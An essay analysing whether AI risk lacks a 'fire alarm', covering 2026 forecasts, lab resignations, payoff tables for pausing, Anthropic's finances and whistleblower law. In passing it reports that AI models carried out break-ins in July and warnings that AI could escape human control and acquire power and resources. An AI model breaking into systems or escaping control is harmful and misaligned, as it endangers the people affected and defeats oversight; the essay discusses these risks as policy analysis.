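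Two recent results cast doubt on the slower forecasts. Both suggest that the panel has underestimated the pace of progress, though neither shows that AGI is close. The median expert estimated that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an AI solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, that month.

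Yudkowsky's prediction about timing therefore looks good, though it is too early to call it correct. If AGI arrives in 2028, then two years beforehand experts were still giving dates decades too late, much as Wilbur Wright did. If it arrives in 2050, we can't infer from disagreement in 2026 what people will say shortly before it arrives. He also expected forecasts to stay about as murky as they were, but some forecasters think theirs are improving. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, thanks to better models and evidence.

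The predictions about sceptics were part of a scenario that Yudkowsky himself called implausibly specific. In it, AGI is one piece away, and people still point out that no AI can write computer science papers or talk sensibly with a human. AI now does both. It also does some of the research, and SiliconANGLE notes that Claude completed an AI safety experiment with minimal human input. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI that seemed really smart in conversation would already be AGI. By that standard AGI arrived some time ago, which most of the expert panel would deny. His more general point has held up better, because people again decided that an impressive task had needed less than they thought.

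He also wrongly expected the heads of major research groups to still be publishing articles against worrying about extinction. Several of them now warn about it themselves. Unless AGI is still a long way off, he was substantially wrong about what the last years before it would look like.

Whether people can talk about AGI without embarrassment depends on where they are. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which suggests that speaking still had consequences. Three years later, within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Critics have also changed their complaint. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. An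 engineer who raises the alarm may now look like a salesman, which is unpleasant but different from looking frightened or silly.

Yudkowsky's prediction covered both talking and acting. Talking has become much easier, but people still lack common knowledge that acting is acceptable, so the part about acting holds.

Yudkowsky's last prediction was that any general panic would be a coincidence, "set off by a Hollywood movie", and would concern relatively trivial dangers. The nearest thing to a panic, in the autumn of 2026, followed a researcher's warning about human extinction and a summer of real incidents, so he was wrong about both the trigger and the subject. He was partly right about coincidence if Lichtenberg is correct that anger over data centres had made the public receptive. Many people who worry about AI are worried about dangers other than extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old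 truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

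## No agreed action to take

A student who thought the smoke might mean fire could report it. Reporting was the obvious thing to do, took little effort, did no harm if he was wrong, and was enough, because the staff would handle the rest. People who worry about AI have proposed many responses, but none has all four of these properties.

| Response | Obvious? | Cheap? | Harmless if mistaken? | Sufficient? |
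|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the smoke | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical alignment research | Fairly, but people dispute which kind | Fairly | Mostly, but it may help companies release riskier models | No |
| A temporary pause | No | No | No, it delays benefits and may help careless rivals | No, it buys time |
| An international ban | No | No | No, it gives up benefits and may need force | Perhaps, while it holds |
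| Regulation and audits | Fairly | Fairly | Mostly | Not alone |
| Refusing to work at a frontier lab | No | Not for the person who refuses | Unclear, a less careful person may take the job | No |
| Working there to improve safety | No | Yes | No, it may speed up the race | No |

Outside audits are probably the closest thing to an obvious response to AI risk. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left in August 2026 to join METR, asks companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks. OpenAI also wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. But people who agree about the danger still disagree about most other responses, whereas three students who agreed that the building was on fire would hardly have argued about whether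 to report it. Some people leave frontier labs because of the risk, and others join them for the same reason.

Most of the responses have drawbacks. A company that paused could fall behind its competitors, and a ban would also prevent whatever good the forbidden systems might have done. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban as extreme and says it would outlaw promising progress. Benton thinks just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but companies that agreed to do so might be breaking antitrust law.

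A response to AI can be mistaken in two ways. The danger may not be real, in which case a long pause would needlessly delay new medicines. The response may also make a real danger worse, for example if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. A student who reported the smoke risked only the first kind of mistake, which would have embarrassed him briefly.

Nobody has shown that any of the responses would be enough. In September 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit the risk of catastrophe but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks before the speech, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. An enforced worldwide ban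 might be enough while it lasted, but governments would have to agree to it first.

### How Yudkowsky's recommendation changed

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay was about one action, starting alignment work now. This is among the responses in the table that are most like reporting smoke. A researcher could begin the next morning without anyone's permission, and would have lost some time if AGI turned out to be a century away. The essay's argument about embarrassment is most plausible here, because little else stood in the researcher's way.

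By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected this work to succeed. On 1 April he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening claim that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

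A year later an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the Time magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called this better than nothing but refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent them.

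Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares calls for a treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that the treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared to back it with military force. Yudkowsky said that any result short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* (2025).

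The smoke study fits a ban much less well than it fits alignment research, because one student could report the smoke but no individual can stop AI training around the world. If Yudkowsky was right in his 2017 essay that no sign of AGI would ever be clear enough to produce general agreement, then rival states seem unlikely to agree to a treaty giving up the technology. He and Soares think such a treaty is realistic if world leaders come to understand the danger. The ozone treaty shows that agreement doesn't always require an undeniable sign, but the gases it restricted were far easier to give up than AI.

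An individual can still take a small, easy step towards a ban by saying publicly that he wants one. Fear of looking foolish could easily stop him. His silence would also do more harm than a researcher's embarrassment did in 2017, because a researcher could work on alignment whatever his colleagues thought, while a treaty needs many people to support it and to know that others do.

### Whether to stay or leave

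On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He rejected each company's argument that it must get to self-improving AI before its rivals because only it will use the technology morally, and the argument that the United States must get there before China. He offered those who leave a place to go at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

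Bengio also explained why he had been slow to act. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. The second excuse sounds like diffusion of responsibility, but neither has much to do with looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm that made worry respectable might not have prompted him to act sooner, because he wanted to carry on with work he loved.

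He granted that there are "real reasons to continue" at a lab, such as better access to information and resources. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, makes the fullest case for working at one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try to build superintelligence. But he argues that in the actual world, a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation.

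Carlsmith answers each objection. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that he could be right to work there even if it didn't, as long as his own work helped. He accepts that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on safety, and that he is making this worse. He worries that his colleagues will influence his views, so he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with them. He published his reservations because outsiders may read his move as an endorsement. One is that the company might someday need to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

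Holden Karnofsky also works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, one of its founders. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he made a blunter argument. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He rejected the idea that all the companies are racing reluctantly and would slow down if the others did. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew.

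That claim about rivals looks weaker now that the heads of OpenAI and xAI have backed a slower pace. But the companies haven't slowed down together, so Karnofsky may still be right about what they would do if a competitor left.

His estimate also counts only the work lost when people leave, but a resignation can have a larger effect as a public statement. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention than earlier ones with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes this to public endorsements of the warning by important staff who still worked there. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's endorsement as a current employee may well have been more persuasive together than either would have been alone. This suggests that no single choice is right for everyone at a lab, and a tenth resignation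 would surely get less attention than Coxon's did.

Benton says his former colleagues believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He says many of them are terrified, so they don't need to see someone else look worried before they recognize the danger.

### Companies founded because of the danger

The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is the most awkward example for the comparison between AI and the smoke-filled room. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, OpenAI's founders said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

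In 2021, seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. Anthropic says it aims to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too.

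Critics say these companies sped up the race they were worried about. Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 and later led its research infrastructure team, explained in a letter published in December 2026 why he had left three months earlier. He still thought the founders were sincere, but was no longer sure that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He argued that people who believe they will do more good than their rivals come to see getting ahead as a good deed, and that decisions that might make the company fall behind became very hard to approve. *顶尖工程师闪辞* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, lists the changes he described. Anthropic's staff at first debated whether to work on making models more capable at all. The company then decided to keep up with the frontier without accelerating it, and it now treats AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing.

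Other critics go further. Coxon, who did research at both companies, wrote that neither was "acting responsibly" (statement reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion by imagining the AI industry with and without Anthropic. He says he feels worse about the version without it, but nobody can observe that version. Rivals adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's within months, which supports the company's account of a race to the top. But Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause alone, as one would expect from Zarkesh's account. Neither fact shows how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because these companies exist.

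The founders' worry seems to have been real. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. But their sincerity makes the example a bigger problem for the analogy. They noticed the danger early, warned others and acted, as Yudkowsky argues people should, and they may have made the danger worse. In the experiment, leaving the waiting room could not make the smoke thicker, so Latané and Darley could simply count how many students acted.

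### When no option looks good

A person may therefore sit still because he can't find a response that he expects to help. Suppose he puts the chance of danger at *p*. If the danger is real, a certain response has a chance *q* of helping and a chance 1 − *q* of making matters worse. Suppose also that helping gains 100, making matters worse loses 100, and responding always loses 1, even if there is no danger. The response is then worthwhile when 100*p*(2*q* − 1) > 1.

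| Chance that the response helps if the danger is real | Chance of danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 1% |
| 60% | More than 5% |
| 51% | More than 50% |
| 50% | No chance is high enough |

The student in the smoke-filled room was in the top row, where even a slight suspicion of fire justified acting. Someone in the bottom row shouldn't carry out the response even if he is certain that AI is dangerous. An alarm that removed embarrassment wouldn't change this, because embarrassment isn't part of the calculation. He needs better evidence about which responses work.

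A lab employee who sees the danger but has no agreed action to take looks much like the students who stayed in their chairs. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at the labs. People had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. They had not concluded that there was no danger, so their calm is not evidence of safety, and it is not the effect that Latané and Darley found.

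In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky told people who say that nothing can be done to spend two hours by the clock sincerely trying to think of something. He suspected that few had done so, because it is comfortable to believe there is nothing they should be working on. He also thought that anyone who had really looked and found nothing should be much more alarmed than most people who say this seemed to be.

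This is a good reply to people who haven't looked. The search takes only two hours and does no harm if AI turns out to be safe. Karnofsky also listed 39 projects in his interview that he wanted people to take on, so it is now harder to maintain that no useful work exists. But Yudkowsky gave no evidence of how many people had tried, and the reply doesn't work against those who have. Carlsmith spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and the work left him more pessimistic. Yudkowsky worked on alignment for many years before deciding it would not succeed in time.

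Two hours may be enough to find a useful project, but not to work out whether joining Anthropic would speed up the AI race. People who have studied that question for years still disagree. It would help to ask someone who isn't acting what he would do tomorrow if everyone around him agreed that AI was dangerous. If he has an answer ready, the people around him may be holding him back, but if he doesn't, their agreement wouldn't get him to act.

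## Commercial incentives to carry on

A person at an AI company may believe in the danger, know how he would respond, and still not act because doing so would make his company lose money or fall behind a rival. The students in the smoke study had no such reason to stay in the room. They could finish the questionnaire later, and they weren't competing with anyone. Yudkowsky's alarm works by removing embarrassment, so it can do little for someone who has a different reason to carry on.

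### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or continue training their most capable models. The illustrative figures below show how much one company values each outcome, counting profit, reputation and its own safety.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| The company continues | 4 | 2 |

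Both companies prefer pausing together, which gives each a payoff of 3, to continuing together, which gives each 2. But each company gets 1 more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has overlooked the danger or taken the other's calm as a sign of safety, and both would still continue if everything in the table were common knowledge.

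Now suppose that pausing makes a company look timid, which lowers its payoff by 1. Continuing is then better by 2. An alarm that makes pausing respectable removes the embarrassment, but continuing is still better by 1.

The result is different if a joint pause is worth 5 to each company, perhaps because their leaders have come to take the danger more seriously. A company then does best to pause if its rival pauses (5 against 4) and to continue if its rival continues (2 against 1). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If embarrassment still reduced the payoff from pausing by 1, pausing would never be the better choice, so an alarm that removed the embarrassment could determine whether the companies pause.

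| Version | If the rival pauses: pause or continue | If the rival continues: pause or continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pause worth 3, pausing is embarrassing | 2 or 4 | 0 or 2 | Continue |
| Joint pause worth 3, after an alarm | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Continue |
| Joint pause worth 3, penalty of 2 for continuing | 3 or 2 | 1 or 0 | Pause |
| Joint pause worth 5, pausing is embarrassing | 4 or 4 | 0 or 2 | Continue |
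| Joint pause worth 5, after an alarm | 5 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Do what the rival does |

The alarm argument therefore works for companies that would gladly pause if they were confident their rivals would too. If a company would gain by continuing even after its rivals had paused, an alarm isn't enough, and the companies need an enforceable agreement. The expected penalty for breaking it has to be larger than the gain from doing so. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain.

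Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes keep a pause going without an enforcer. Suppose each will pause only as long as the other does. A company that breaks the pause gains 1 that year, then loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 3. It has no net gain from cheating if it expects the race to last at least one more year on average. But the arrangement works only if each company can tell whether the other is training, and it fails if a company thinks one year's lead would win the race outright.

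Coordinating in a stag hunt also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If five rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to pause for there to be an even chance that all five do.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a joint slowdown in September, but the companies did not then slow down together. This is a clue to their real payoffs, which nobody can observe. Perhaps each company would still have gained by continuing while the others paused, or perhaps each doubted that the others meant it. Outside inspection would help in either case, but penalties would also be needed only if each company stood to gain by continuing.

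A warning shot could succeed where an alarm fails, because it can change the payoffs. Suppose an incident convinces both companies that if either continues, the risk lowers each company's payoff by 2. Continuing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where common knowledge can help again.

Congress could also change these incentives. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. If the government can stop a release, a company has less to gain by continuing alone. This would matter less to a company that mainly wanted the model for its own research.

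Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked senators for mandatory standards and independent audits. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That worry is justified if a joint pause is worth only 3, because a company will then keep a voluntary promise only until it can gain by breaking it.

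### The size of the incentive

Anthropic's share offering gives some idea of how much investors think continuing is worth. In November 2026, the company sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The sale raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The offering came ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's widely read warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

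The high share price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. An investor who refuses to buy gives up the profit and is no safer, because somebody else will buy the shares. A company that pauses alone is in much the same position.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, about twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025. But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought on short contracts.

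The same filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, and some payments run to 2045.

Commitments like these make a pause more expensive. A company that rents computers by the month can save money by training less, but one that has signed a long lease must still pay for them. It could use the spare machines to serve customers, but only if there were enough demand.

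Anthropic could probably still afford a short pause. It has to spend about $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months, as Ortutay reports, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its part of the share sale raised about $79 billion more before fees. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause. It delayed training its next model in the same month as the share sale, so commercial incentives do not rule out caution altogether.

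A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests the cuts may be a response to cheaper rivals. Customers who can switch to a cheaper model can also switch to a better one. Anthropic will also probably need to raise more money soon, from investors who have just paid for fast growth.

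OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027. Until then it has to persuade private investors that it isn't falling behind, and afterwards it will have to persuade public investors too.

### When the warning is also a selling point

Everyone in the experiment's waiting room would have preferred less smoke, but a striking new ability in an AI model frightens some people and attracts others, often for the same reason. A model that can find weaknesses in any computer system is dangerous if a criminal uses it, but very useful to a bank that wants to find its own weaknesses first.

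Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He meant this as a reason to stop, but someone deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company might see the claim about revolutionizing any field as a reason to invest.

This makes it harder for any advance in AI to serve as a fire alarm. Yudkowsky expected people to dispute whether each advance showed that AGI was near. But even if they agreed that it was, some could call for a halt while others invested more, because an AI advance, unlike a building's fire alarm, can signal a commercial opportunity as well as a danger.

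An advance can also undo the effect of common knowledge. Suppose two companies value a joint pause at 5, and each would pause if it trusted the other. A breakthrough then raises the value of continuing alone from 4 to 6. Unless the breakthrough also makes the companies more worried, continuing is now better for each company whatever its rival does, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The advances that most alarm outsiders could therefore make a voluntary pause least likely.

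### What insiders say and risk

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Neither company immediately replied to the news agency's questions. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

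*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's response, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". This wording leaves room for some factual disagreement, so the post goes a little too far in concluding that the two men never disagreed about the facts. Still, it is hard to blame the company's course on a failure to notice the smoke when its chief executive largely agrees with the man who resigned over it. The payoffs explain that course more easily, because a chief executive can share a researcher's fears and still think his company would do worse by stopping alone.

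David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in early October. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that this was becoming too dangerous as AI grew more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that no single mistake could cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. Robinson calls the company's culture "broken" in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

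OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible but mostly don't address Robinson's complaint about speed.

Both men had already decided to leave when they spoke, and someone who wants to keep his job has more to lose. In the earlier arithmetic, a person acts when the expected benefit exceeds the bother plus the embarrassment he would suffer if he was wrong. An employee may also lose his job or his shares, even if he is right. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, and speaking up is worth 100 if the danger is real. The bother is 1, the embarrassment of a mistake is 30, and the loss from retaliation is 30.

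| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no legal protection | 20 | 55 | Stays silent |
| Alarm only | 20 | 31 | Stays silent |
| Legal protection that cuts the loss to 10 | 20 | 35 | Stays silent |
| Alarm and legal protection | 20 | 11 | Speaks |

With these figures he needs both. Other figures would give other results, but in general an alarm can't make up for a large enough financial loss.

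In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

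Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a model that might one day escape human control was not illegal. An employee who reports accounting fraud therefore has better protection than one who reports a danger to everybody.

Federal whistleblower protection written for AI employees was still a proposal in August 2026. California has a law, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. The September Senate draft would override state AI laws, possibly including California's, depending on the final wording.

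Retaliation is hard to tell from ordinary discipline. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation, and that remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

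On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers, accusing them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three were on the safety team and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Any company may have good reasons to protect its secrets, especially if they would help someone steal or misuse a model. But a worried colleague can't be sure which disclosures the company would forgive, and so may well say nothing to anyone outside.

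### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if others did not. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter.

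Some signers were safety researchers, and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and presumably object more to Anthropic's warnings than to its racing. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people thought the company's words and actions didn't match, but is weak evidence of how many thought it should stop.

Anthropic answers this kind of criticism by saying that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. According to the Associated Press, it had also said before Coxon's posts that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The critics and the company could agree on every figure in the first payoff table, including the payoff of 1 for a company that pauses alone, which Anthropic wants to avoid.

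But the table covers only what the companies gain, and Anthropic's argument is about everyone else. A pause by Anthropic could leave the public worse off if it only handed the lead to a more reckless company, but better off if it slowed the whole race or persuaded governments to act, even if Anthropic lost money. Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that a pause would only hand over the lead. That is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

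### Whether the industry profits from fear

The smoke study also had nobody who could gain by shouting "fire". Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, thinks AI companies do gain from raising the alarm. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to possible future catastrophes, which makes the current harm from their products seem small.

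Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In 2021 the European Commission's lists of AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives who signed kept to it. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the companies' warning about extinction and praising voluntary American rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the law. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked than that they plotted this together.

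The broken moratorium is weaker evidence than he suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, a sincere company wants everyone to pause but will not pause alone, so it calls for a moratorium and carries on. A cynical company would do the same, so we can't tell from the companies' behaviour in 2023 whether they were sincere.

Kayser-Bril also finds it telling that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. That could equally suggest that frightening the public is bad for business. He might reply that danger makes an AI model sound powerful, whereas it doesn't make a reactor's electricity any better. This is a fair point, and sceptics quoted in the press often make it. Coxon felt the need to deny that his posts were a "marketing stunt".

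The Senate draft gives his theory some support. It would let the federal government block extremely dangerous models while taking away state laws that deal with present harms. But several of the groups most worried about extinction, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, signed the coalition letter that opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media also signed the letter, which mentions protecting children from chatbots, so people can evidently worry about both kinds of harm at once.

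Fear also seems to be losing the industry some goodwill. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. The results are also dated only a day after Coxon resigned, so they can't show much about his effect. Public hostility matters less to a company if investors and business customers keep paying.

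The best way to judge whether a company believes its own warnings is to look at what it gives up because of them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. If a sincere company would warn about extinction 90% of the time and a cynical one 80%, a warning raises that estimate only to 53%. If a sincere company would cancel a valuable launch on safety grounds 60% of the time and a cynical one 20%, a cancellation raises the estimate from 50% to 75%.

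OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model around the start of October because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reports. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their models' break-ins in July and paused some of their testing. A company that only wanted to seem powerful would hardly want customers to think it couldn't control its own product, and it could have advertised in a less damaging way.

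These actions are stronger evidence of good faith than an essay or an open letter, but they do not prove it. A cynical company might cancel a launch to avoid lawsuits, or disclose a break-in because the victims were likely to find out. The employees' warnings are even harder to explain as marketing. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to be free to criticise OpenAI, and he had nothing to gain from making its products look impressive.

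Casey Newton says in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) that the labs are "lousy messengers" on safety but that it would be foolish to ignore them. That seems right, because a motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence without making it false. If the cigarette companies had announced in 1953 that their product was deadly, and had done so purely to distract people from something else, smoking would still have caused cancer.
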